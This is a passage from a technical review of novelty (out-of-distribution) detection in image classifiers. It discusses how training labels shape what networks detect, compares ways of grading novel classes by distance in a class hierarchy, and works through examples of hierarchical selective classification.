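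The two networks differed in more than their labels, however. The first trained on dogs and 99 other kinds of thing, while the second trained only on dogs, so some of the second network's advantage could come from having nothing else to learn. The experiment shows that a network can classify dogs without learning anything that helps detect a new breed, but it can't show how much of the 23-point gap the labels caused.

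In the same experiment, the breed network was also better at detecting novel objects that were not dogs, with an AUROC of 95.2% compared with 81.1% for the other network. Long and colleagues suggest that such objects have none of the features that distinguish breeds, so the network gives them low confidence. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because it doesn't determine where a teapot, for example, would fall along the directions that separate breeds. It could fall between the familiar breeds or far out on one side.

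### Comparisons that change only the labels

Long and colleagues isolated the effect of labels by keeping the ImageNet-1K training images the same, replacing every label with its parent in the class hierarchy, and training again. The best AUROC that any detector achieved fell on every test set they used. But they reused the same tests, and some images that were novel under the old labels may be familiar under the coarser ones. Part of the drop may come from images that a detector was right to accept.

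Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues avoided this problem in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* by grouping novel species according to the rank at which they become unfamiliar. They trained networks on 210,323 photographs of 745 bird species, labelled by species, genus, family or order. They trained each network from scratch, so no earlier training could have included the novel birds. When the novel birds came from unseen orders, a network trained on order labels reached an AUROC of 73.2%. Finer labels raised that figure, species labels most of all, although recognising a new order doesn't seem to require telling one sparrow from another. Species labels also gave the best results for unseen families and genera, where networks trained on family and genus labels scored 77.4% and 76.0% respectively.

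These results fit the point that finer labels can only add directions to S. But Lang and colleagues tested only labels at least as fine as the novelty they wanted to detect. They did not test whether a network trained on orders could detect a new species within a familiar genus, which would be equivalent to the unseen dog breed.

They also offer a different explanation, that networks which classify familiar inputs more accurately tend to detect novel ones better. Species labels did improve accuracy. When Lang and colleagues converted a species network's answers into orders, those answers were more accurate than the ones from the network trained on orders. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, they trained networks to identify species while making genus, family and order hard to read from the networks' features. As they strengthened this pressure, the networks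 became less accurate on familiar species but better at detecting new species in familiar genera, until the loss of accuracy became too large.

Labels can also differ in what they describe. DomainNet contains pictures of everyday objects in six styles, including photographs, paintings, clip art and quick sketches. Long and colleagues used pictures of 300 objects in five of the styles to train one network to name the object and another to name the style. They tested both networks on 50 unseen objects in the familiar styles. Using maximum softmax probability to detect these objects gave an AUROC of 75.1% with the object network and 51.4% with the style network. None of the 15 detectors exceeded 52.4% with the style network.

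This comparison is stronger evidence about labels than the dog experiment because both networks trained on the same pictures. But the networks differed in the number of classes as well as in what the labels described, with 300 classes for one and five for the other. In the linear theory, five classes give at most four directions, so the style network might have missed new objects partly because it had so few classes.

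### Differences that the labels did not require

Read strictly, the theorem implies that a network can't detect any change outside S. Long and colleagues also used DomainNet to test this. They tested both networks on familiar objects in the sixth style, which neither had trained on, and repeated the experiment with a different style held out each time. An object network doesn't need to learn about style, so its detectors should have scored 50%.

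| Unseen style | AUROC, network trained on styles | AUROC, network trained on objects | Objects named correctly in the unseen style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw (quick sketches) | 94.8% | 80.4% | 14.5% |
| Infograph (infographics) | 82.4% | 76.2% | 21.9% |
| Clipart | 84.5% | 53.0% | 61.7% |

The object network scored close to 50% only for clip art. Long and colleagues point to the network's accuracy, shown in the last column. The network could still name most objects in clip art, so the features it relied on had probably changed little. A quick sketch of a dog lacks most of the features the network uses to recognise dogs, so the change of style affects S.

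This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. We can calculate S before running a detector in the two-dimensional example, but not for a collection of photographs. When a detector succeeds on photographs, someone can therefore always claim that the difference was in S. The accuracy figures are some independent evidence for that claim, but they come from only three styles.

Long and colleagues built a *separability probe* to find out how well a trained network could in principle distinguish novel images from familiar ones. They froze a network trained on ImageNet-1K, then trained a linear classifier to separate the two kinds of image using the network's *features*, the numbers it computes just before the logits. They gave the classifier half the novel test set as labelled examples, which an ordinary detector doesn't get. The table compares the probe with the best of ten detectors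 on the same network.

| Test set | What it contains | Best detector, AUROC | Probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | novel classes close to familiar ones | 77.2% | 96.8% |
| NINCO | hand-checked novel classes | 85.2% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet-C | familiar classes with noise, blur and similar damage | 86.2% | 98.7% |
| ImageNet-R | familiar classes in drawings and other renditions | 88.5% | 96.4% |
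| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs of the familiar classes | 58.9% | 66.5% |

On SSB-hard, the harder half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the features contain most of the information needed to separate the novel images, but the detectors fail to use it. The probe scored about as high on a network with a different architecture, and it still reached 95.4% with only a tenth of the novel images as examples. So the 77.2% reflects a limit of the detectors more than one the labels placed on the network. Similarly, the position of the breed at (2, 3) distinguished it from the beagles, but maximum softmax probability did not capture that difference.

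A high probe score doesn't prove that the network has learned what makes the novel classes novel. With labelled examples, the probe can learn to recognise those particular classes, or patterns in how people collected the pictures. The probe's score on ImageNet-C shows that it also responds to differences that have nothing to do with class.

The ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R results are evidence against the strict reading, because the correct label stays the same in both sets. Detectors picked out damaged photographs of familiar classes more easily than the novel classes in SSB-hard. Long and colleagues suggest that training on ImageNet-1K adds unintended factors to S.

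How much a network discards also seems to depend on how varied its training images are. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem about networks trained on only one kind of image, such as medical scans. If such a network keeps only the information it needs for the labels, it keeps nothing that marks an image as a scan. For a network trained on medical images, they report an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits, so the detector accepted more than half of the digits as familiar. They acknowledge that real networks may not discard everything the labels don't require.

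Much the same team measured the compression in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026). They trained networks on eight narrow datasets, including satellite pictures, tissue samples and yoga poses, and estimated how many directions the features varied in. Each feature vector had 2,048 numbers, but on six of the datasets the estimate was close to the number of classes. On the other two, it was about 13 times the number of classes for photographs of waste and 62 times for rocks. The paper attributes the rock result to pictures within one class varying so much that the network can't remove the variation without losing information it needs.

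Some information survived even on the six compressed datasets. In 28 of 30 training runs, novel images had, on average, larger components outside the main class directions than familiar images. Under the strict theorem, there would be no difference.

### Features learned without the label set

If labels limit what a network learns, one remedy is to use features learned without them. In *self-supervised* learning, a network trains on a task whose answers come from the data instead of from human labels. SimCLR, for example, trains a network to match two altered versions of the same picture.

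Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that such a task can also limit what a network notices. If the network keeps only the information its training task needs, and that information is independent of the classes, then no detector built on its features can tell familiar classes from novel ones. The proof parallels the one about scans, with the training task in place of the labels.

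They tested this by holding out a quarter of the classes in each of three datasets: facial expressions, car models and dishes of food. A network trained with labels, using maximum softmax probability, reached AUROCs of 70.8%, 69.2% and 78.8%. Detectors based on SimCLR scored at most 55.0% on expressions, 52.7% on cars and 64.4% on food. On the faces, the SimCLR network responded only weakly to the mouth and eyebrows, which is where expressions differ. Two photographs of one person smiling and frowning share most of what SimCLR needs to match pictures. (A model that receives the class names as text did much better on cars and food but not on expressions.)

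These networks were small and learned only from the dataset at hand. Larger self-supervised networks learn from huge and varied image collections, and their performance depends heavily on the test. *Beyond the Class Subspace* used one called DINOv2 without further training. The resulting detector flagged almost all images that were not tissue samples (an FPR95 of 1.09%) but missed most images of held-out tissue types (an FPR95 of 81.21%).

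Yang, Kar and colleagues found that when DINOv2 was trained further on the familiar classes, its features varied along fewer directions as training went on, and detection errors generally rose. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports that simple further training on these classes makes detection worse.

The best results so far for features without labels come from Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They used DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, without changing it. One of their detectors calculates the average of the familiar images' features and how the features vary around it, then flags any image whose features lie too far from the average, given that variation. It doesn't use the images' class labels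 or the number of classes.

With 200 ImageNet classes as familiar, this detector's AUROC on SSB-hard rose from 71.4% with the smallest DINOv3 network to 86.5% with the largest, and on NINCO from 70.0% to 90.8%. Long and colleagues' best detectors scored lower on both sets, but they were tested with 1,000 familiar classes, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a network can clearly detect many novel classes without any training on the label set, which a strict reading of the theorem would not predict.

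DINOv3's training data may explain both the good results on ImageNet and the poor ones on tissue samples. It very likely included pictures of many things that count as novel in these tests, so the network's features may already separate them from the familiar classes even though the label set leaves them out. Unusual types of tissue are probably much rarer in that data. Lang and colleagues trained from scratch to exclude overlap between the training data and the novel classes, and Barkley and colleagues did not test how much of their improvement depends on it.

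Good features also don't determine which differences should make an image novel. If a detector learns without labels from photographs of 100 dog breeds other than the whippet, a whippet is novel when the designer lists each breed as a separate class, but not when the designer calls all the photographs "dog". The detector gives the whippet the same score either way, so with a fixed threshold it will be wrong under one of the two label sets.

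## Grading novelty by distance in a class hierarchy

A detector that can only accept or flag an input doesn't distinguish one novel class from another. If the familiar classes are beagles and trucks, an unseen dog breed and a teapot get the same flag, although the breed is much easier to mistake for a familiar class. Researchers describe this difference by grading novel classes by how close they are to the familiar ones. A class hierarchy is a convenient way to measure closeness because anyone can count its edges, but there are several ways to count them.

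### Four measures on one tree

This tree shows how many photographs an imaginary collection has of each class:

- object (1,600)
  - animal (800)
    - dog (400)
      - beagle (200)
      - foxhound (100)
      - Airedale (100)
    - cat (400)
  - vehicle (800)
    - truck (800)

The familiar classes are "beagle", "foxhound" and "truck". The novel ones are "Airedale", a breed of terrier, and "cat".

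*Hop distance* is the number of edges from a novel class up to the lowest ancestor it shares with a familiar class. The Airedale is one hop away because its parent, "dog", is also the parent of the familiar class "beagle". The cat is also one hop away because its parent, "animal", is an ancestor of "beagle". Most people would call the cat more novel, but the two get the same distance because the tree divides dogs into breeds but not cats. If "Persian" and "Siamese" were below "cat", each would be two hops away.

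*Shortest path* counts the edges from the novel class up to the shared ancestor and down to the familiar class. The Airedale is two edges from the beagle, and the cat is three. *ProHOC* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2025) uses the same measure to grade answers. If a system calls an Airedale "animal" when the best available answer is "dog", that answer is one edge off.

*Wu–Palmer similarity* adjusts for depth, so that two classes with a specific ancestor in common count as closer than two that share only a general one. For classes a and b, it is

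2 × depth(lowest shared ancestor) / [depth(a) + depth(b)].

Depth here is the number of nodes from the root down, so "object" has depth 1 and "dog" has depth 3. The Airedale and the beagle get 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75, and the cat and the beagle get 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 0.57.

*Lin similarity* has the same form but replaces depth with *information content*, which is −log p(c), where p(c) is the share of the collection in class c, so rarer classes have higher information content. With logarithms to base 2, "dog" has a value of 2 because it covers a quarter of the photographs, "beagle" has 3 and "Airedale" has 4. The Airedale and the beagle have a similarity of 2 × 2 / (4 + 3) = 0.57, and the cat and the beagle have a similarity of 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.40.

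Lin similarity depends on what the collection contains. Adding 1,600 photographs of cats makes dogs a smaller share of the collection, which raises the similarity between the Airedale and the beagle from 0.57 to 0.67.

### Adding a node to the tree

Suppose the designer decides that "dog" is too broad and inserts a "hound" node between "dog" and the two familiar breeds. The Airedale is still one hop from "dog", but its path to the beagle is one edge longer.

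The designer may also want every breed to sit at the same depth, as species do in a biological taxonomy. The Airedale then needs its own group, "terrier", between it and "dog", which puts it two hops from "dog" instead of one.

| Measure for the Airedale | Original tree | With "hound" | With "hound" and "terrier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hop distance | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shortest path to the beagle | 2 | 3 | 4 |
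| Wu–Palmer similarity to the beagle | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Lin similarity to the beagle | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The photographs, the label set and the classifier are the same in all three columns, so a detector gives the Airedale the same score each time. But by hop distance the Airedale is now more novel than the cat, which is still one hop away. If test results were grouped by hops, the Airedale would move from the "near" group to a farther one, and both groups' averages could change even though the detector is the same.

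The new nodes don't change the Lin similarity because they don't affect how many photographs fall under "dog", "beagle" or "Airedale". It would change if the designer moved the Airedale to a different branch.

### Seven distances from familiar birds

Uneven depth is less of a problem in biology, where every species has a genus, a family, an order and so on. Lang and colleagues used these ranks to build iNat2021-OSR, a test based on a collection of 10,000 species of plants, animals and fungi. For the version with 745 familiar bird species, they sorted the other species by hop distance to the nearest familiar bird.

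| Hops | Lowest rank shared with a familiar bird | Novel species |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | genus | 297 |
| 2 | family | 180 |
| 3 | order | 170 |
| 4 | class (all birds) | 94 |
| 5 | phylum (other vertebrates, such as mammals) | 930 |
| 6 | kingdom (other animals, such as insects) | 2,972 |
| 7 | none below domain (plants and fungi) | 4,607 |

They trained networks on species labels and used the largest logit as the familiarity score. At one hop, single networks reached an average AUROC of 68.0%. Averaging the logits of five networks raised that to 70.1%. AUROC generally rose with distance, and novel species that were not birds were much easier to detect than a new species in a familiar genus.

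However, one hop isn't equally difficult in every dataset. In a second version with 1,501 familiar insect species, single networks reached 75.3% at one hop, about seven points more than for birds. The insect networks were also trained on more photographs and named familiar species more accurately, so the gap may not come from the insects themselves.

Fleischmann, Bennette and Inkawhich found a similar pattern with aircraft in *Establishing baselines and introducing TernaryMixOE for fine-grained out-of-distribution detection* (2023). Their class hierarchy has three levels: manufacturer (Boeing), family (Boeing 747) and variant (Boeing 747-200). With an ordinary classifier, using maximum softmax probability as the novelty score, AUROC rose from 75.4% on unseen variants of familiar families to 88.4% on unseen families, but only to 89.1% on unseen manufacturers.

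AUROC did not always rise with distance. In the tests by Lang and colleagues, it fell between six hops and seven, so plants and fungi were harder to tell from familiar birds than insects were. They suggest this happened because photographs of birds often have plants in the background. Leaves and branches therefore appear throughout the training images, and the network may score a photograph of a plant as familiar even though the label set contains no plants.

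They did not test this explanation, for example by removing the backgrounds. But it fits what Bitterwolf and colleagues found in other test sets, where background objects affected the results. Hop distance compares only the labeled classes, so it does not account for everything else in the picture that a detector responds to.

The best detector also depended on how far away the novel classes were. The largest logit did best from one to six hops, but at seven hops a score that measures how much five separately trained networks disagree did better.

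### The familiarity trap

Lang and colleagues call the difficulty at short distances the *familiarity trap*. A network tends to confidently mistake a novel class for the familiar class it most resembles. They cite Dietterich and Guyer's hypothesis that networks detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones, which may explain the trap. An unseen warbler has most of the features that identify a known warbler, so few familiar features are missing.

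A short distance between the known and new classes helps with many other tasks. A network that has learned one species of warbler can learn another more easily than it can learn a mushroom, because it can reuse much of what it has learned. In novelty detection, the same overlap makes the new species harder to detect as novel.

To weaken the trap, Lang and colleagues used the method mentioned earlier that makes genus, family and order hard to read from a network's features. They call it *hierarchy-adversarial training*. They added outputs that predict the genus, family and other broader ranks from the network's features. Training improves these outputs as usual, but it reverses the sign of their corrections before passing them back to the shared part of the network. In effect, the shared part of the network minimises

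L(species) − λ [L(genus) + L(family) + …],

where each L is the prediction loss at one rank and λ sets the strength of the pressure.

At one hop, this raised the AUROC for birds from 68.0% to 69.9% with almost no change in accuracy on familiar species. Detection got worse at larger distances. A plausible reason is that features shared by a whole family help a network detect birds from other families, which lack them.

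The improvement at one hop is weak evidence for their explanation, because the opposite treatment also helped. When Lang and colleagues trained networks to predict the broader ranks well, AUROC at one hop rose to 69.3% for birds, 0.6 points below the adversarial networks. For insects, both treatments reached 76.6%. The adversarial networks have a clearer advantage in area under the precision-recall curve. They scored 69.1% for birds, compared with 65.9% for the opposite treatment and 64.8% for ordinary training.

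Adversarial training moved the average features of novel species away from those of their closest familiar relatives, as intended, and the opposite treatment moved them closer. AUROC improved in both cases, so the distance between these averages can't fully explain the improvement.

### Trees that do not follow appearance

In these experiments, Lang and colleagues explicitly assume that species further apart in the taxonomy look less alike. They considered ImageNet's hierarchy unsuitable for this kind of test because its classes sit at irregular depths and because earlier research had found it a poor guide to granularity.

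Wallin and colleagues had more specific complaints about tieredImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with a tree based on WordNet. "Laptop computer" sits under "portable computer", nine edges from "computer keyboard", which is under "electronic equipment", even though a photograph of an open laptop shows a keyboard. "Analog clock" and "digital clock" are siblings under "timepiece", but a round dial with hands looks very different from a row of lit digits. WordNet groups the clocks by what they do, which makes sense for a dictionary of meanings.

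They therefore redrew the tree by three criteria:

- Siblings should share visual features.
- Classes that look alike should be a short distance apart.
- Each internal node should have enough children for a network to learn what they have in common.

The third criterion removed narrow branches such as "duck", which had only two children. The number of internal nodes fell from 234 to 66. Wallin and colleagues left out ten classes that didn't fit anywhere, including "umbrella", "hourglass", "thimble" and "guillotine".

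The redrawn tree suits their goal of having a system assign a broader class to an object whose own class it hasn't seen. A system can recognise an unseen clock as a "timepiece" only if timepieces share some visible feature. They acknowledge that their approach can't work where sibling classes have no visual features in common.

But redrawing the tree changes what its distances can show. If a researcher moves classes closer together because they look alike and then finds that detectors struggle with novel classes at short distances, the result shows only that detectors struggle with classes that look alike to the researcher. The bird results are better evidence that distance in a tree predicts difficulty, because biologists didn't arrange species to suit an image classifier.

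Even the bird taxonomy, though, measures how closely birds are related, so it predicts difficulty only to the extent that related birds look alike. Distances in WordNet reflect meaning, while distances in the redrawn tree reflect appearance. The meaning of "near in the tree" therefore depends on the tree and the criterion used to build it.

Appearance isn't easy to capture in a tree either. Wallin and colleagues give an example from the aircraft dataset, whose tree they did not redraw. One manufacturer's familiar aircraft were small, and its unseen one was a large passenger plane that shared few visible features with them. In the redrawn tree, "game equipment" was the hardest group for their system. Its photographs contain players and clutter as well as balls.

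### Grading by shared attributes

One alternative to a tree is to count how many features a novel class shares with a familiar one. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which does this for unseen bird species using attributes that people had already annotated in the dataset. The benchmark grades each unseen species by how similar its attributes are to those of the closest familiar species. It then ranks the unseen species and divides them into "easy", "medium" and "hard", with the most similar ones counted as hard.

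The choice of attributes can determine which class counts as closer. Suppose the list contains only ear shape, coat and leg length. A beagle has drooping ears, a smooth coat and short legs. An Airedale shares only the drooping ears, while many cats share the smooth coat and short legs, so such a cat counts as closer to the beagle. If the list also includes a long muzzle and round pupils, the Airedale shares three of the five attributes and the cat still shares two, so the Airedale counts as closer.

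The same benchmark grades its other datasets differently. For aircraft, it uses hop distance in the manufacturer's catalogue, which forms a three-level tree. An unseen variant is hard if it belongs to a familiar family, medium if only the manufacturer is familiar, and easy if neither is. For cars, it compares class names. *Open-Set Recognition* calls the car groups the most troublesome to define, and merges "medium" with "hard" because both turned out about equally similar to the familiar cars. For ImageNet, the benchmark derives the classes from distances in WordNet.

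A "hard" class in this benchmark can therefore be a bird with similar markings, a plane from the same product line or a car with a similar name. Researchers still report separate scores for the easy and hard groups, as in *SphOR* (2025). These scores can be used to compare detectors on one dataset, but not to judge whether a hard bird is as novel as a hard car.

### Grading by difficulty for one classifier

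Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, grade novel classes by the classifier's own mistakes. They wanted to avoid the bias of ImageNet-O, whose makers had selected images that fooled one network, ResNet-50. Every other network they compared did better than ResNet-50 on that set.

They start with ImageNet-21K and remove the familiar classes and those that overlap with them. For each remaining class, they run 150 photographs through the classifier and average its familiarity scores. The higher the average, the harder the class is for that classifier. They sort the classes by this average and take 11 groups of 1,000 at evenly spaced points in the ranking, from severity 0 to severity 10. They test the classifier on 50 other photographs from each class.

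They repeated this for 525 classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, with maximum softmax probability as the score. AUROC fell with each severity level and was close to chance at severity 10. The method almost guarantees this pattern, because severity 10 contains the classes that the classifier had already given high scores.

Across the 525 classifiers, most of the novel classes appeared at every one of the 11 severity levels, so a class that was among the easiest for one network could be among the hardest for another. Galil and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of a novel class is "usually subjective". However, a few unusual classifiers could be enough to spread a class over all 11 levels, so the finding doesn't show that typical networks disagree that much.

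A few classes were hard for nearly every network. The viceroy is a butterfly that closely resembles the monarch, a familiar class in ImageNet-1K. A thin black line across the hindwing distinguishes the two. All 525 classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs.

People still make choices in this method. Galil and colleagues kept the viceroy because it is a different species, but their software lets users remove such look-alikes if the two can count as the same for their task. It offers the same option for manufactured objects, such as a cue ball and a ping-pong ball. The two balls differ mainly in the games people play with them, which a close-up photograph may not show.

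Contamination may also affect the hardest levels, because the test set is COOD, in which Bitterwolf and colleagues found many familiar objects. Classes with many images of such objects would tend to get high familiarity scores and move towards severity 10. The method may therefore grade some classes as difficult partly because the model correctly recognizes familiar objects in their images.

The grades are useful in practice because a change of detector can help much more at one level than at another. For the best network in the comparison, replacing maximum softmax probability with a score called ODIN raised AUROC by 0.4% at severity 0 and by 9% at severity 10. Some other networks got worse as severity increased.

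### Degrees of shift and the sorites paradox

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that deciding whether an image is novel is the same kind of problem as the sorites paradox. In the paradox, someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time. No single removal seems to turn the heap into something that isn't a heap, yet at the end there is no heap. Similarly, an image can differ from the familiar ones by any amount, and they see no precise point at which it becomes novel. They propose measuring how much the image differs instead of deciding whether it is novel.

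Their measure relies on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions so that a picture and a matching text get similar features. The method has four steps:

1. They write short texts that combine an object with a style, such as a drawing or a blurry photograph, and compute CLIP's features for each.
2. They train a rotation of the features so that one half changes mainly with the object and the other half mainly with the style. The first half measures semantic shift and the second covariate shift.
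3. They apply the same rotation to the features of pictures.
4. For each test picture, they measure the distance in each half to similar ImageNet-1K pictures. In practice they use the tenth-nearest one, because the very nearest may be a fluke.

They graded 11.6 million pictures from ImageNet-21K in this way, divided each kind of shift into eight levels, and tested eight detectors on one ResNet-50 classifier. Most detectors gained nearly 40 points of AUROC between the smallest and the largest semantic shift. Maximum softmax probability gained about 5.6 points per level. GradNorm and RankFeat gained only 1.3 and 0.8 points per level, so the grading hardly predicts difficulty for these two detectors. Covariate shift had a smaller effect on most detectors.

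Some of the 40 points probably come from the labels rather than the detectors. Every picture in the test counts as novel when AUROC is calculated, including those at the smallest shift. Long and colleagues point out that these pictures can have labels like "African bush elephant" when "African elephant" is a familiar class. A detector that accepts the elephant as familiar is arguably right, but its AUROC falls.

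Long and colleagues describe CLIP as a fair "referee", assuming its training data included all the relevant kinds of data. They object to grading by a classifier's own difficulty because that classifier was trained only on the familiar classes and may misjudge the rest. But CLIP is also a trained network, and which objects it treats as similar depends on the captions in its training data. The rotation also doesn't fully separate objects from style. Using only the half of its features meant for objects, CLIP identified the correct ImageNet-1K class for 67.5% of pictures, close to the 70.1% it achieved with all its features. Using only the half meant for style, it was still correct for 7.3%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

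The comparison with the heap fits a series of pictures that blend gradually from one object to another. It fits the viceroy less well, because biologists can say that a viceroy isn't a monarch however small the visible difference is. It also doesn't fit the earlier case of the cat and the label that could mean "dog" or "animal", because measuring the cat's distance from the dogs more accurately wouldn't show which class the designer meant.

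A designer who uses a continuous scale in a working detector still has to choose a cut-off, and the same paradox arises for inputs just above and just below it.

### Three outcomes instead of two

A compromise is to keep separate categories but add one, so that the system labels each input "familiar", "near" or "far". Fleischmann and colleagues proposed this for a system that finds aircraft in satellite images and passes them to a classifier. The extra category separates unseen aircraft models, which are useful to detect, from first-stage errors, such as a piece of jetway mistaken for an aircraft. The researchers suggest two thresholds on the maximum softmax probability. Inputs above both are familiar, those in between are unseen aircraft, and those below both are something else.

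Their results show that a detector that does well at one boundary can do poorly at the other. One method, trained on extra images as examples of novelty, separated unseen aircraft from dogs, scenes and cars with an AUROC of 100%. But its AUROC was only 72.6% for separating unseen variants from familiar ones, lower than the ordinary classifier's 75.4%.

Peng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-dimensional Semantic Surprise Framework Based on Low-Entropy Semantic Manifolds*, also use three outcomes and claim to be the first to do so, although the aircraft proposal is two years older. They replace the single score with three numbers, which together they call *semantic surprise*:

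- *Conformity* is the distance from the average of all familiar training inputs, adjusted for how those inputs vary.
- *Novelty* is the distance to the nearest *prototype*, a point that represents a typical member of a familiar class.
- *Ambiguity* is the distance to the nearest prototype divided by the distance to the nearest one from a different class. It reaches 1 when the input lies midway between two classes.

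The second and third numbers help identify different kinds of unseen breed. The earlier example has one prototype each for beagles at (2, 1), huskies at (2, −1) and vehicles at (−2, 0). A new breed at (2, 0) has a novelty of 1 and stands out by its ambiguity, which is also 1. A breed at (2, 3) stands out by its novelty of 2, but its ambiguity is only 0.5 because it is 2 units from the beagles and 4 from the huskies.

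A separate classifier turns the three numbers into one of the three outcomes. In the main experiment, the familiar classes came from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. All of CIFAR-10 counted as near, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, counted as far. The method's F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes, was 0.53 out of a possible 1. The best earlier method given the same three numbers scored 0.45.

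In this experiment, Peng and colleagues defined "near" by their choice of datasets. Every CIFAR-10 picture counts as near, whether it shows a cat or an aircraft, and however closely it resembles a familiar class. They also used a predefined class hierarchy to train their network to keep related classes together, so this grading isn't independent of such hierarchies.

Their overall risk score also depends on the chosen penalties, which are 5 points for accepting a near input as familiar and 6 for accepting a far one. The score divides the total penalty by the total a system would receive for calling everything familiar. A designer who worries more about convincing look-alikes might reverse the two penalties, which could change which method scores best.

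### Where the gradings disagree

Novel classes that are close to familiar ones are usually harder to detect, whether closeness is measured by ancestry, product line or CLIP's features. But these measures can differ sharply for particular pairs of classes.

| Pair | Position in a tree | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop and computer keyboard | nine edges apart in tieredImageNet | share a visible keyboard |
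| Analog and digital clock | siblings in tieredImageNet | few visual features in common |
| Viceroy and monarch | different genera of one family, so two hops apart | all 525 classifiers confused them most of the time |

The viceroy is two hops from the monarch because they belong to different genera. By that measure, it should be easier to tell from a monarch than a butterfly in the monarch's own genus would be, but it was one of the hardest classes for almost every classifier that Galil and colleagues tested. Taxonomy predicts difficulty well on average because relatives tend to look alike. It fails for mimics, which are among the cases a person would most want a detector to flag.

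## Detectors that answer with a broader class

A detector can also answer with a broader class from the hierarchy. If the familiar classes include beagles and huskies and a photograph shows a whippet, the detector could answer "a dog, but none of the listed breeds" instead of only flagging the photograph as novel. The correct answer for a novel input is the lowest ancestor it shares with a familiar class, which is the node that hop distance counts up to. Researchers call this task *hierarchical novelty detection*. Wallin and colleagues give the example of a driving system that recognises an unfamiliar unicycle as a slow-moving vehicle.

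When a detector trained on beagles and huskies answers "dog" to signal a novel class, the answer implies that the photograph shows a dog and that the dog is neither breed. A classifier can support the claim that it's a dog without any notion of novelty, by giving a broader class whenever it can't distinguish between narrower ones. The claim about the breed is harder to support, because a blurred photograph of a beagle can be as hard to classify by breed as a photograph of a whippet.

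### Giving up detail to avoid mistakes

Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*, built a classifier that chooses how specific to be. They count an answer as correct if it names the true class or any of its ancestors, so "beagle", "dog" and "object" are all correct for a beagle. A classifier could then reach 100% by always answering "object". To prevent this, they reward each correct answer by how much it narrows down the possible classes. For a node v, the reward in bits is

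r(v) = log₂(leaves in the whole tree) − log₂(leaves under v).

The designer sets a minimum accuracy, and an algorithm called DARTS looks for the classifier that earns the highest average reward while meeting it. For each photograph, the classifier picks the node with the largest value of

[r(v) + λ] × p(v),

where p(v) is the total probability of the leaves under v. DARTS adjusts λ until the accuracy on a set of labelled photographs reaches the minimum.

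Suppose a tree has "object" at its root and four leaves: "beagle" and "husky" under "dog", and "car" and "truck" under "vehicle". The reward for a correct answer is 2 bits for a leaf, 1 for "dog" and 0 for "object". Each label's score is its probability multiplied by the sum of its reward and λ. A classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.40 for "beagle", 0.35 for "husky" and 0.25 for the two vehicles together. With λ = 0, "beagle" scores 0.80 and "dog" 0.75, so the answer is "beagle". With λ = 1, "beagle" scores 1.20 and "dog" 1.50, so the answer is "dog". When λ is above 3, the answer is "object".

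On 1,000 ImageNet classes, an ordinary classifier of the time named the right class for 41.5% of photographs. When Deng and colleagues required 90% accuracy, DARTS named a leaf for 28% of the photographs, an intermediate class for 55% and the root for 17%.

Another test ran DARTS on photographs of five classes, three of them dog breeds, that had been removed from a smaller dataset and its tree. DARTS often chose the correct broader class, which a classifier limited to leaf classes cannot do. But its accuracy guarantee covers only the classes it was trained on.

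*Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) uses a simpler rule, which starts at the most probable leaf and climbs towards the root until the total probability under the current node reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, the photograph above is labelled "dog", because 0.40 is too low and 0.75 is enough. Raising the threshold can only move the answer further up the same path, so it cannot make a correct answer wrong.

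Goren and colleagues measure how much detail an answer keeps by its *coverage*, which is 1 for a leaf, 0 for the root and 0.5 for "dog" in the four-leaf tree. For one large ImageNet network, a threshold of 0.77 cut the share of wrong answers from 13% to 4%, while average coverage fell from 1 to 0.8. They also show how to use labelled examples to pick a threshold that achieves a chosen accuracy with high probability.

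Those examples come from the familiar classes, so the chosen accuracy isn't guaranteed for whippets. If the network gives a whippet a probability of 0.95 for "beagle", the rule answers "beagle" at any threshold up to 0.95. In both methods, the probabilities of the listed breeds add up to the probability of "dog", so an unlisted breed gets none.

### Adding a novel class at every node

In *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) tried two designs for a system that labels a familiar input with a leaf class and a novel one with a broader label such as "novel dog" or "novel animal".

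In the *top-down* design, each internal node has its own classifier for choosing among its children. A photograph starts at the root and moves to the most probable child as long as the classifier at the current node is confident. Lee and colleagues measure confidence by how far the probabilities are from an even split. For k children with probabilities p₁ to p_k, this is

D = −[ln(k p₁) + … + ln(k p_k)] / k.

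If the root gives "dog" 0.75 and "vehicle" 0.25, D is 0.14. If the "dog" node then gives "beagle" 0.53 and "husky" 0.47, D is only 0.002. With a threshold of 0.05 at both nodes, the detector moves the photograph down to "dog", stops there and labels it a novel dog. Lee and colleagues trained each node's classifier to split its probabilities evenly for photographs from other parts of the tree, such as trucks at the "dog" node. The weakness of this design is that errors accumulate on the way down, since a mistake at the root spoils every later decision.

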